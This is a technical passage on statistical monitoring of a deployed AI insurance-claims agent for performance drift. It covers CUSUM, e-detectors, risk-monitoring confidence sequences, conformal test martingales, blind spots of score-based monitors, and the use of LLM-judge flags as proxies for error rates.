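The window in the window-limited CUSUM does not cause this problem. It limits how far back the rule searches for the start of a change, but the rule still compares every observation with the original baseline. A window that is too short delays the alarm, but a continuing drift moves further from the baseline and eventually triggers it.

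Periodically updating the baseline has a similar effect to using a moving reference. Suppose the insurer re-estimates the normal error rate every 90 days and restarts the monitor. By the cube-root formula, a drift slower than about 0.05 errors a day takes more than 90 days to detect, so the insurer will probably update the baseline before the alarm sounds and treat the higher rate as normal. A drift at that speed adds about 1.9 percentage points to the error rate every year.

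## Theory: false-alarm guarantees without a model of the data

The theory behind CUSUM assumes that the operator knows how normal data are distributed. Newer monitors can limit false alarms without that knowledge, and some require only that each loss lie between 0 and 1. Suppose again that labels for the claims agent arrive instantly.

### Why a daily 5% test fails

A 5% significance test run once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. An insurer that runs a fresh test on each day's claims takes that chance every day. If the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 60 days is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

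Pooling all the data since launch slows the build-up of false alarms, because consecutive tests then share most of their data, but it doesn't stop it. A two-sided 5% test repeated after each of 50 equal batches has about a 32% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and that probability approaches 100% as testing continues. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the effect with simulated yes-or-no data and a standard confidence bound meant to fail 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they checked it once, but when they kept checking as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure quickly rose above 10%.

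The insurer could divide the 5% among the days, giving day i a share of 6/(π²i²), since these shares add up to 1. On day 60, the test would need a p-value below about 0.000008. This correction restores the guarantee but wastes evidence because it ignores the overlap between the tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the corrected bounds were much looser than a bound designed for continuous checking.

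### Testing by betting

Suppose the insurer wants to test the hypothesis that the agent's probability of error, given everything seen so far, never exceeds 5%. Imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets against this hypothesis. Before each decision the bettor chooses a stake λ. The return is r = z − 0.05, where z is 1 if the decision turns out wrong and 0 if it is right, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

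1 + λr.

The stake may depend on past results but not on the next one. It must stay between 0 and 1/0.05 = 20 so that wealth can't become negative.

With λ = 0.632, each error multiplies wealth by 1.6 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.968. These are the likelihood ratios of the CUSUM tuned to a jump from 5% to 8%, and their logarithms are 0.470 and −0.032. The bet also works when no likelihood ratio is available, for example when z is the fraction of a payment that the agent got wrong and can have any distribution between 0 and 1.

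If the hypothesis is true, no stake has a positive expected return, so the bettor's expected wealth never rises above 1. The probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For example, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. The average wealth at stopping is at most 1, but if more than 5% of runs reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1. An operator who sets the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often they check.

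The bettor's wealth in this game is an e-process, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if nothing has changed. If the agent's error rate were 8% from the start, the bettor's wealth would reach 20 after about 370 claims.

### A new bet at every possible change time

A single bettor who starts at launch does badly if the agent first behaves well for a long time. After 100,000 claims at a 5% error rate, the bettor's wealth is about e⁻⁷⁰⁰, for the same reason that a CUSUM without its reset would fall to −700. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new bettor with one unit before every observation. If all active bettors use the same stake, their total wealth M follows a simple recursion:

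M₀ = 0,  Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) × (1 + λₙrₙ).

The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α. With λ = 0.632, M is exactly the Shiryaev–Roberts total for a jump from 5% to 8%.

The average run length is at least 1/α. As with the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, this is because the expected total wealth rises by at most one unit per observation when nothing has changed. The argument doesn't require independent observations or a stable distribution.

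By the same argument, the probability of a false alarm within the first n observations is at most nα. With a guaranteed run length of one million claims, the chance of a false alarm in the first 60 days is therefore at most 6%. This limits the problem Liang and colleagues warned about, that a long average run length can hide many early false alarms.

The operator can also track the largest individual wealth, which gives a version of CUSUM. The sum never alarms later than the maximum at the same threshold, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when normal behaviour itself varies. The operator can average several detectors with different stakes, as with mixture rules, and keep the false-alarm guarantee.

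Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point margins from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before any improvement was at most −1. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the method raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. The example shows how little the operator has to specify, but one famous case can't establish the method's typical delay.

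### The price of never raising a false alarm

Like CUSUM with a constant threshold, an e-detector will usually raise a false alarm eventually. An operator can instead keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α by giving later bettors less money. If the bettor who starts at observation j receives 6/(π²j²) units, the bettors receive at most one unit in total, so Ville's inequality applies to their combined wealth.

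Bettors who start later then need larger gains to raise an alarm. One who starts after 100,000 claims receives about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ units. For a jump from 5% to 8% at that point, with α = 5%, the first-order delay is about 3,300 claims. If the jump comes after ten years of normal operation, the delay is about 4,200 claims. An e-detector with a run length of one million claims has a delay of about 1,710 claims in either case.

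*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) points out that the delay under this stricter guarantee has no upper limit. Still, this agent processes a few thousand claims in only a few days. The stricter guarantee might be worthwhile if an alarm triggers something drastic, such as withdrawing the agent. If staff can investigate a false alarm and restart the monitor, a guarantee on the average run length is usually more practical.

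### Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that raises an alarm only when a system's error has risen by more than a tolerance, so harmless shifts don't trigger it. They call a system's expected loss its risk, which for the claims agent is its error rate. If the distribution keeps changing, they monitor the running risk, the average risk since monitoring began.

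The monitor uses a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that all hold at once with a stated probability, however often the operator looks. It works in four steps:

1. The operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the original error rate from labelled decisions made before deployment.
2. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as two percentage points.
3. As labels arrive, the monitor updates a lower bound on the running risk from a confidence sequence.
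4. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The operator divides the permitted false-alarm probability δ between the two bounds. If the running risk never exceeds the original risk plus the tolerance, a false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of ever raising one is at most δ, however long the monitor runs.

The first bound makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm than the tolerance suggests. If the insurer estimates the original 5% error rate from 2,000 decisions, the upper bound is about 6%. With a tolerance of two points, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the running risk exceeds about 8%, although the insurer meant to tolerate a risk of only up to 7%.

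When labels arrive in delayed batches, the monitor updates the lower bound after each batch. Because a confidence sequence holds at all times, an irregular schedule doesn't cause extra false alarms. But each batch has to be representative of the decisions it covers. If fraud investigators report frauds before they confirm honest claims, the first labels from a week will give a misleading error rate for that week.

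In experiments on images, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the monitor could separate harmful from harmless changes. Among several distortions of handwritten digits, only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the classifier's error by more than the tolerance of 10 points. Fog added to photographs was consistently harmful only at its highest severity. The monitor also consistently detected a simulated drift that grew in steps every 200 observations. Only the first 200 observations came before the drift, so the experiment did not test how a long calm period would affect detection.

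### How calm history hides a gradual drift

The running risk gives old decisions the same weight as new ones. Suppose the claims agent works normally for 100 days and then its error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. After n days of drift, the running risk has risen by

0.1 × n(n + 1)/2 ÷ (100 + n) points.

This reaches one point on day 56, when the current error rate is already 5.6 points above normal. The agent has made about 1,600 extra errors by then. A longer calm period makes the dilution worse:

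| Calm days before the drift | Running risk up 1 point | Running risk up 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Day 56 (current error rate 10.6%) | Day 86 (13.6%) |
| 365 | Day 96 (14.6%) | Day 142 (19.2%) |
| 1,000 | Day 152 (20.2%) | Day 221 (27.1%) |

These figures ignore sampling noise, and the confidence bounds would add more delay. A 60-day label delay would add 60 days to each figure, so even in the first case the alarm couldn't be expected before day 116, by which time the current error rate would be 16.6%.

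The running risk also responds slowly to abrupt changes. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 8% after 100 stable days, the running risk takes another 200 days to rise by two percentage points. The proof is still sound, because its guarantee applies to the running risk. An insurer might want to monitor that quantity if it is concerned about total losses since launch, but not if it needs to know whether the agent is safe today.

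### Remedies for dilution

The simplest remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, is to start a separate test at every observation and sound the alarm when any of them does. The test that starts on the first day of the drift has no days from before the drift in its average, so its running risk is up by one point after 19 days. The guarantee then changes from a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm to an average run length of at least 1/δ observations before one. A δ of 5% would guarantee an average of only 20 observations, so the operator has to choose a much smaller value.

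An e-detector restarts in the same way. Suppose the insurer tolerates an error rate of 7% and uses a stake tuned to 9%, with a run length of one million claims. For the same drift, the expected evidence reaches the threshold on about day 40, when the error rate is 9%. That is less than half the 86 days in the table, and it does not depend on how long the agent worked normally beforehand.

Both of these methods need a baseline or a limit on acceptable error. Shekhar and Ramdas developed a method that can also work without one, by starting a new confidence sequence at every observation and sounding the alarm when no single value lies inside all of them. Its average run length is at least 1/α, even with dependent data. Their earlier method, from *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), instead compares a confidence sequence running forwards in time with others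 running backwards. The backward sequences typically require independent observations.

When the baseline is unknown, the detector first has to estimate it from the data. For a three-point jump and a run length of one million claims, Shekhar and Ramdas's theorem on detection delay requires about 1.8 million claims before the change, or nearly five years of the agent's work. The detector may well succeed with less history, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

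Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the running risk. Their hypothesis is that the expected loss at every step, given the past, is at most a limit ε. They bet against it with a single e-process, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most δ without assuming independence.

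Testing the current risk doesn't remove dilution by itself, because the bettor still has to choose a stake from past data. In their experiments Timans and colleagues use

λ = (μ̂ − ε) / (σ̂² + (μ̂ − ε)²),

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the average and variance of the losses so far, with an upper limit of 1/(2ε) on the stake. If μ̂ is below ε, the stake is zero. With ε = 7% and 100 calm days, the average in the claims example passes 7% only on day 86 of the drift, so the bettor doesn't even start betting until then. Their general bound on the delay also grows in proportion to the time of the change.

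Timans and colleagues therefore suggest a sliding window that discards old observations. With a ten-day window, the average in the example passes 7% on day 25. They acknowledge that a short window makes false alarms more likely. If wealth is also calculated only from observations in the window, each day's wealth comes from a different bet, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance that wealth will ever reach 1/δ. The e-detector argument still guarantees an average run length of 1/δ, but that is only ten observations at the δ of 0.1 in their experiments.

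The method did much better than that minimum in tests. Timans and colleagues tried it on a growing share of unfamiliar images, on satellite photographs from later years than the training data, and on a ship's gas turbine with a slowly decaying compressor. They report that their e-process kept false alarms within the limit and had the shortest delays among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the observed running average with ε was often faster but caused too many false alarms.

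### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales check for any change in the data and do not require a limit on acceptable error. They assume that the data are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning every ordering of the observations is equally likely. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable.

The method gives each observation a score for how strange it looks, such as the gap between a prediction and the true outcome. The conformal p-value is the fraction of scores so far that are higher than the newest one, with ties broken at random. Under exchangeability, successive p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the data's distribution.

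A bettor can therefore bet on the next p-value. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the multiplier

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and here sets the direction of the bet. A bet on small p-values, with ε = −1, multiplies wealth by 1.48 if the next p-value is 0.02 and by 0.6 if it is 0.9. The average multiplier over all p-values is 1, so Ville's inequality again limits false alarms. Some changes leave the p-values evenly spread, and no betting strategy can detect those.

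Gradual drift is hard to detect with this method because each new observation joins the comparison group. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 simulations of several drifts and found that the martingales consistently detected only the sharp ones. A slow harmful drift and a slow harmless one produced similar paths. After a shift, the wealth could also start to fall as the new behaviour became normal. They tested one simple betting strategy, so a better one might detect more, but the comparison group would still absorb a slow drift.

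WATCH aims to avoid alarms about harmless changes in the inputs. If the insurer starts receiving more roof claims, an ordinary conformal martingale may raise an alarm even though the agent handles them well. WATCH weights each old score in proportion to g(x)/f(x), where f and g are the old and new input distributions. A classifier estimates this ratio as data arrive. The weighted p-values remain evenly spread if P(Y|X) is unchanged and the classifier's estimate matches the change in the inputs.

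A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, determines when WATCH starts adapting and helps to explain an alarm. If both martingales rise, the likely cause is an input shift too extreme for reweighting, whereas a concept shift is more probable if only the main one rises. In a test on photographs with altered brightness, an ordinary martingale soon raised an alarm at a very mild alteration, while the weighted one did so only at the most severe.

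Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem after publishing earlier versions of the paper. The p-values are independent only if the order of earlier values doesn't affect each new observation, though the values themselves may. A counterexample with three observations shows that the original theorem fails without this condition. The input-shift test in WATCH meets the condition, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments. An agent whose answer depends on the claim it handled just before would violate the condition.

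Prinster and colleagues also compared detection speeds for concept shifts on three datasets. The table gives average delays in observations:

| Dataset | Martingale, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, same limit | Martingale with restarts, run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor with restarts, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
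| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, the martingales were more than three times as fast as the risk monitor. But restarting cut the risk monitor's delay by about three quarters or more, enough to match the martingale on the bike data. Some of that improvement comes from the weaker guarantee, but the martingales gained far less from the same change, so dilution probably explains much of the risk monitor's original delay.

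### Learning what to watch for

All these methods require the operator to choose a score in advance, which is hard for text and images because they can change in so many ways. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that learns the score from the stream. The score is a witness function, f̂, which should give higher values after the change than before it.

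At each step, the bettor estimates when a change might have happened, splits the past data at that point, and trains a classifier to tell the two parts apart. The classifier becomes the witness function for the next observation. The rules of the game allow the bettor to refit the classifier at every step because it uses only past data.

A fair bet also needs the witness function's average value on normal data, which the operator doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set of m normal examples, Z₁ to Zₘ, so the return at time t is

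rₜ = f̂ₜ(Xₜ) − [f̂ₜ(Z₁) + … + f̂ₜ(Zₘ)]/m.

They put this return into the e-detector recursion with a stake of 0.5. Because the average is an estimate, they call the result an asymptotic e-detector. Its average run length is guaranteed to be at least 1/α only in the limit as m grows.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that the calibration set comes from the same distribution as normal data. The bettor may not use the calibration set when choosing the witness function. The possible witness functions must have bounded values and be simple enough that a large calibration set gives accurate estimates of all their averages at once. The time to a false alarm must also satisfy uniform integrability, which limits how heavy its tail can be.

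The theorem doesn't specify how large m must be. With 30 calibration scores and a standard deviation of 0.22, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.04. If the estimate is 0.04 too low, a bettor with a fixed witness function has an expected gain of 2% on every normal observation. In simulations, however, Zhou and colleagues found that the average run length exceeded its target in every setting except one, which had a calibration set of ten and a target of 10,000. They chose m = 30 for their experiments.

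They tested several bettors on real data from three sources. Some used embeddings, which are numerical representations of text or images. Another used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. An ensemble combined this bettor with one that used embeddings.

In restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The language-model bettor was the fastest apart from a detector given the direction of the change in advance, which was only slightly faster. In separate tests on bird photographs, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% and the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The ensemble was the fastest on the bird photographs.

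The third source was an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Zhou and colleagues compared the drafts with the doctors' final versions from the 60 days before and after a software update in February 2026. All the adaptive bettors beat the fixed ones, and the ensemble and an embedding bettor did best. The language model's questions suggested that drafts contained less unnecessary material for doctors to remove after the update.

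The scribe example also shows that the method can't tell an improvement from a decline, because it doesn't use labels of right and wrong. The alarm was correct, but the shift was not harmful, since many doctors said the update had improved the notes.

All three experiments used abrupt changes. The calibration set stays fixed, so it couldn't absorb a slow drift, but the drift would give the classifier no clear point dividing old data from new. The language model that answers the yes-or-no questions must also stay the same. If its provider replaces it without notice, the monitor may raise an alarm because of the replacement, even if the monitored system hasn't changed.

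### When observations depend on each other

The assumption of independence is doubtful for many deployed systems. Xie argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for language models in use, because users adapt to earlier responses and tools create feedback loops. A conformal martingale may then grow because observations depend on each other, even if the system hasn't changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor and the theorem of Zhou and colleagues both require independent observations, though the monitor doesn't require a fixed distribution.

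E-detectors and the test of Timans and colleagues allow dependent data, but only if the probability of an error, given everything that has already happened, stays within the limit at every step. Clustered errors, such as those from a fraud ring's similar claims, can break this condition. Right after an error, the probability of another might be 50%, even if the agent's long-run error rate is 5%. The guarantee for a 5% limit then no longer applies, and the test can accumulate strong evidence of a shift although the agent is no worse than usual.

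If the clusters stay within single days, the insurer can restore the guarantee by betting once a day on the fraction of claims decided wrongly, but detection is slower. The stake still can't exceed 20, because a larger one would make wealth negative after a day with no errors, so an error rate of 8% multiplies wealth by at most about 1.6 a day. For an average run length of 1,000 days, the alarm then takes about 15 days. With a separate bet on each claim, it would take less than two days, but only if the 5% limit held for every claim given the ones before it.

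## Theory: changes that a proxy signal cannot reveal

False-alarm guarantees hold for whatever signal the monitor receives, but they don't ensure that a fall in accuracy will affect that signal. Until true outcomes arrive, the signal has to be a proxy. Some declines in accuracy leave every possible proxy unchanged, and many others have only a slight effect on the proxy being monitored.

### Why no detector can find a pure concept shift without labels

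Suppose a court rules that the insurer's policy covers a kind of water damage that the agent has always rejected. The agent receives 60 such claims a day and keeps rejecting them, so its error rate rises from 5% to 11%. The claim files, the agent's decisions and its confidence all look the same as before.

This is a pure concept shift, because P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. A label-free detector calculates some statistic T from the inputs and sounds an alarm if T falls in some set B. The probability of an alarm is

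P(T(X₁, …, Xₙ) ∈ B) = P((X₁, …, Xₙ) ∈ T⁻¹(B)),

where T⁻¹(B) is the set of input sequences that trigger the alarm. The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of the inputs. If that distribution is unchanged, an alarm is exactly as probable as it would have been without the shift. A detector with a 6% chance of a false alarm in 60 days has a 6% chance of sounding in the 60 days after the ruling.

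The proof covers the agent's confidence, a second model's answer and an LLM judge's grade, provided that the models stay the same and use only the claim file. Randomness in their answers makes no difference because it is unrelated to the ruling. A larger sample or a better detector doesn't help either. Solozobov confirmed the result on card-fraud data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a more general result. To work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy, an operator needs an assumption about the shift that leaves only one possible new P(Y|X), even if they know the old joint distribution of inputs and labels and the new P(X) perfectly.

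The proof does not apply to signals that carry information from outside the claim file. For example, customers who have read about the ruling may complain, and a judge that can search legal news might grade the rejections differently.

### Changes in the agent's own answers

The proof also fails if the agent starts giving different answers to the same claims, for example because its provider has updated the underlying model. The operator can see those answers immediately. If the approval rate rises from 80% to 85% while the claims stay the same, the operator can notice the change without any labels.

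The agent can still get worse without its totals changing. If it wrongly approves 30 more claims a day and wrongly rejects 30 more, its approval rate stays the same but its error rate rises by six percentage points. Rerunning old claims through the agent would reveal the decline. In principle, a decline in the agent itself is therefore easier to detect without labels than an equal decline caused by a change in the world.

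### Conformal blindness

Most monitors reduce each case to a single numerical score, A, and the same proof applies with A in place of X. If the cases are independent and a shift leaves the distribution of A unchanged, no detector that uses only A can detect the shift, however much the inputs have changed.

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an example for conformal test martingales, which use a betting strategy based on how unusual each new score is compared with earlier ones. X and Y follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of ½, so the best prediction of Y is X/2. The score is the probability density of the true outcome Y given X. It gives the tightest predictions of any score, but it depends only on the distance between Y and X/2.

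If the means move to (m_X, m_Y) and nothing else changes, the average of Y − X/2 moves from 0 to m_Y − m_X/2. Any shift along the line m_Y = m_X/2 therefore leaves the scores unchanged. The simulations used 10,000 observations from the old distribution followed by 10,000 from the new one. The martingale grew past 10²⁵⁵ after a shift to (2, 2), which is off the line, but did not grow after the much larger shift to (20, 10), which is on it.

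This score uses the label Y, so a monitor can miss a change even when labels arrive instantly. Missing the change is harmless in this example because P(Y|X) did not change, and the prediction intervals stayed valid and kept their width. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites the result as a case where P(X) stays fixed and P(Y|X) changes, but the Gaussian example is the reverse.

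The same kind of score can also miss harmful shifts, because it ignores whether an outcome lies above or below the prediction. Hallberg Szabadváry's follow-up paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), gives an example where the prediction errors keep their usual sizes but about 98% of outcomes fall below the prediction, up from half. The martingale never raised an alarm, even though a lender who loses money only when borrowers repay less than predicted would lose money almost twice as often.

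### The detectable and hidden parts of a shift

The follow-up paper also measures how much of a shift a score can miss. Let P be the old distribution of the data and T the new one. Write P_A and T_A for the distributions of the score, and P_a and T_a for the distributions of cases that share the score a. The KL divergence then splits into two parts:

D(P‖T) = D(P_A‖T_A) + average over a of D(P_a‖T_a).

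The first part is the change in the scores, which a detector can use. The second is the change among cases with equal scores, which is hidden from it. Neither part can be negative, so a score never carries more evidence than the data behind it. (The theory of detection delay uses the divergence of the new distribution from the old, D(T‖P), and that splits in the same way.)

The split also shows how to construct a shift that the monitor cannot detect, by drawing a score from the old distribution and then a case with that score from the new distribution, T. The resulting distribution is the closest to T in KL divergence among all those that leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

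Hallberg Szabadváry tested this on images, using a simple classifier that recognised handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy. The score was the classifier's confidence in its top answer. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit in the test stream with a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five whose scores were closest to the digit's. The martingale behaved just as it did on digits, although every image was now a letter and the classifier could answer only with digits. When the letters were not matched to the digits by score, the martingale grew exponentially.

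The experiment needed letters chosen specifically to match the scores, so it does not suggest that ordinary shifts often go unnoticed. It is more relevant to an insurer facing fraudsters who can learn what the monitor measures. Unlike the court ruling, the shift in the experiment changed P(X), so a detector run on the images themselves could have found it.

### Why a likelihood-ratio score works for only one target

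If the operator knows the old density p and the new density t, using their ratio A(x) = t(x)/p(x) as the score leaves no part of the change hidden. Among cases with the same score a, t equals a times p, so the two distributions have the same shape within that group and the second part of the split is zero. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (2025) proves that this ratio also gives the most powerful test among those that use conformal p-values.

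The result holds only for the chosen target t. A ratio designed to catch staged roof damage may not respond at all to forged medical bills. Without labels, the operator can compute the ratio only from the inputs. For a pure concept shift, that ratio equals 1 for every claim, so the best possible score is a constant.

In practice the operator doesn't know t and has to estimate it from data collected after the change. One simulation in *Offline changepoint localization* had 400 observations before an abrupt change and 600 after it. The true ratio narrowed the change's location to a range of 76 observations, and an estimated ratio narrowed it to 100. This small loss of precision is encouraging, but a drift that has only just begun provides far less data for estimating the ratio. According to *ARC* (2026), little is known about how a score performs when it only approximates the ratio, and heavy-tailed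 or shifting data make the ratio hard to estimate.

An operator who monitors several scores can detect more kinds of change. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry reports that adding a second score, based on the distance from the centre of the old data, was enough to detect the shift to (20, 10). But if the operator tests each score separately, each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

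### What an imperfect proxy costs in delay

Most proxies lose only part of the evidence. Suppose an LLM judge flags 60% of the agent's wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones. At an error rate of 5%, it flags

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 12.5%

of all decisions. If the error rate jumps to 8%, it flags 14%. The KL divergence between these two flag rates is

0.14 × log(0.14/0.125) + 0.86 × log(0.86/0.875) ≈ 0.0010,

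compared with 0.0081 for the labels. With an average run length of a million decisions, the delay therefore rises from about 1,710 decisions to about 13,900, or 14 days.

The missing 0.0071 is the hidden part of the split. After the jump, the error rate rises from 24% to 34% among flagged decisions and from 2.3% to 3.7% among unflagged ones, but nobody can observe either change without labels.

The cube-root formula gives the delay for a gradual drift. When the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, the expected daily number of flags rises by δ = 0.5 each day, and the variance of the daily count is 1,000 × 0.125 × 0.875 ≈ 109. With a run length of 1,000 days, the delay is (6 × 109 × 6.9 / 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 26 days.

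| Signal | Delay after a jump from 5% to 8% | Extra errors | Delay for the gradual drift | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, if they were instant | 2 days | 51 | 12.5 days | 79 |
| The judge's flags | 14 days | 420 | 26 days | 350 |
| Labels after 60 days | 62 days | 1,850 | 72 days | 2,600 |

Even this mediocre judge reveals the jump much sooner than waiting for the labels would. Its main weakness is false flags, which make up 95 of the 125 flags on a normal day. If it flagged only 2% of right decisions, the detection delay after the jump would fall to about 4,700 decisions. Raising the share of wrong decisions it flags from 60% to 90% would reduce the delay only to about 6,000.

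Similar results exist for physical sensors. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) studies a sensor that saves energy by transmitting only some of its readings. The more energy it uses to transmit, the larger the KL divergence of the available data and the faster the detection. *FAST* (2026) considers an operator who can observe only part of the data at a time and proves that the shortest possible delay is inversely proportional to the KL divergence of the most informative part.

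### When the proxy's own accuracy drifts

These delays assume that the judge goes on flagging 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. Write h for the first rate, f for the second and q for the share of all decisions flagged. The error rate is then

(q − f) / (h − f).

This correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. If h or f has changed, the same flag rate corresponds to a different error rate:

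| Wrong decisions flagged (h) | Right decisions flagged (f) | Error rate if 12.5% are flagged | Error rate if 14% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 10% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 60% | 8% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| 60% | 11.6% | 1.9% | 5.0% |

A steady flag rate can therefore hide a serious decline. If the error rate rises to 11% while h, the share of errors the judge catches, falls to 33%, the judge still flags 12.5% of decisions. This could happen if the agent's new mistakes are subtler than its old ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge grading an agent that handled customers' transactions flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction is useless there, because with a flag rate of q = 0 it gives an error rate of zero or below.

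Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derived the exact error that results from using outdated rates. In the notation above, if the operator corrects with h₀ and f₀ but the true rates are h and f, the estimate for a true error rate θ is wrong by

[θ(h − h₀) + (1 − θ)(f − f₀)] / (h₀ − f₀).

Since most decisions are right, changes in f affect the estimate far more than changes in h. At an error rate of 5%, a one-point rise in f raises the estimate by 1.9 points, while a one-point fall in h lowers it by only 0.1. If f rose by 0.053 points a day, the flag rate would follow the same path as in the gradual drift, and the alarm would sound after about 26 days even though the agent had not got worse.

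Ameur and colleagues also cite evidence that f can change a great deal. In an earlier analysis of web agents, three LLM judges labelled 84% to 88% of successful runs as successful when the runs were short, but only 18% to 48% when they were long. Length alone may not explain the drop, because long runs may differ from short ones in other ways. But an agent that started taking more steps per task could score much worse with such a judge without making more mistakes. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the judge wouldn't reliably help, because on cases the judge usually gets wrong, the majority is wrong even more often than a single verdict.

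A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The difference h − f was 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. Because the correction divides by h − f, a small error in the rates has a much larger effect when this difference is small. When Fiedler used the same rates for both models, one comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. An insurer whose provider replaces the agent's model could face the same problem.

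### Assumptions that link an alarm to the error rate

An alarm from a proxy shows that the proxy has changed. To conclude anything about errors, the operator has to assume that something else has stayed the same, and different assumptions give different answers. Suppose the flag rate rises from 12.5% to 14%. If h and f are unchanged, the overall error rate is now 8%. If instead the error rates among flagged and unflagged decisions are still 24% and 2.3%, the overall error rate is 5.3%.

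Garg and colleagues make the same point about inputs. They describe a change in the inputs that fits both a stable P(Y|X) and a stable P(X|Y), and prove that the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows how much the choice of assumption can matter, using tests in which the share of correct answers changed while the judge's accuracy stayed the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction was off by less than one percentage point on average, while a method that assumed a given score always meant the same quality was off by as much as 14 points.

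The first common assumption is that P(Y|X) is stable and only the mix of claims has changed. The operator can then estimate the new error rate by averaging the old error rates for each type of claim, weighted by the new mix. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends this method to lenders and hospitals that learn outcomes only for some people. The extension also assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, those with known outcomes are typical. Ulichney and Coston note that data cannot directly test either assumption. The operator can partly check whether every type of case has some chance of receiving a label.

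The old labels must also cover the types of case that now arrive. Ameur and colleagues give an example in which the judge's accuracy is unknown for a type of run that makes up 20% of an agent's runs. Without further assumptions, the agent's success rate could be from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from shorter runs gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

Another assumption, called label shift, is that P(X|Y) is stable. Fraud may become more or less common, but fraudulent claims still look the same as before, and so do honest ones. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proves that the frequencies of a classifier's answers then change if and only if the frequencies of the outcomes do, provided the answers are informative enough. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that, under the same assumption,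 the operator can calculate the new error rate without new labels.

*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) describes the new inputs under label shift as a mixture of the old groups, here honest and fraudulent claims, in new proportions. The operator can check whether new claims fit such a mixture. A claim type that belongs to neither group would rule out label shift, but a change in P(Y|X) can produce the same mixture, so a good fit wouldn't prove that label shift occurred.

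Operators could also use several judges. Ameur and colleagues show that if three judges make mistakes independently and each does better than chance, the pattern of their agreements determines both their accuracy and the agent's success rate, without any labels. But judges often share mistakes, especially if they use the same underlying model. In one simulation, assuming independence gave an estimated success rate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. Operators can't tell from the three judges' verdicts alone how strongly their mistakes are linked, so they need other information, such as human grading.

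| Assumption | What it would allow | What the operator can check before labels arrive |
|---|---|---|
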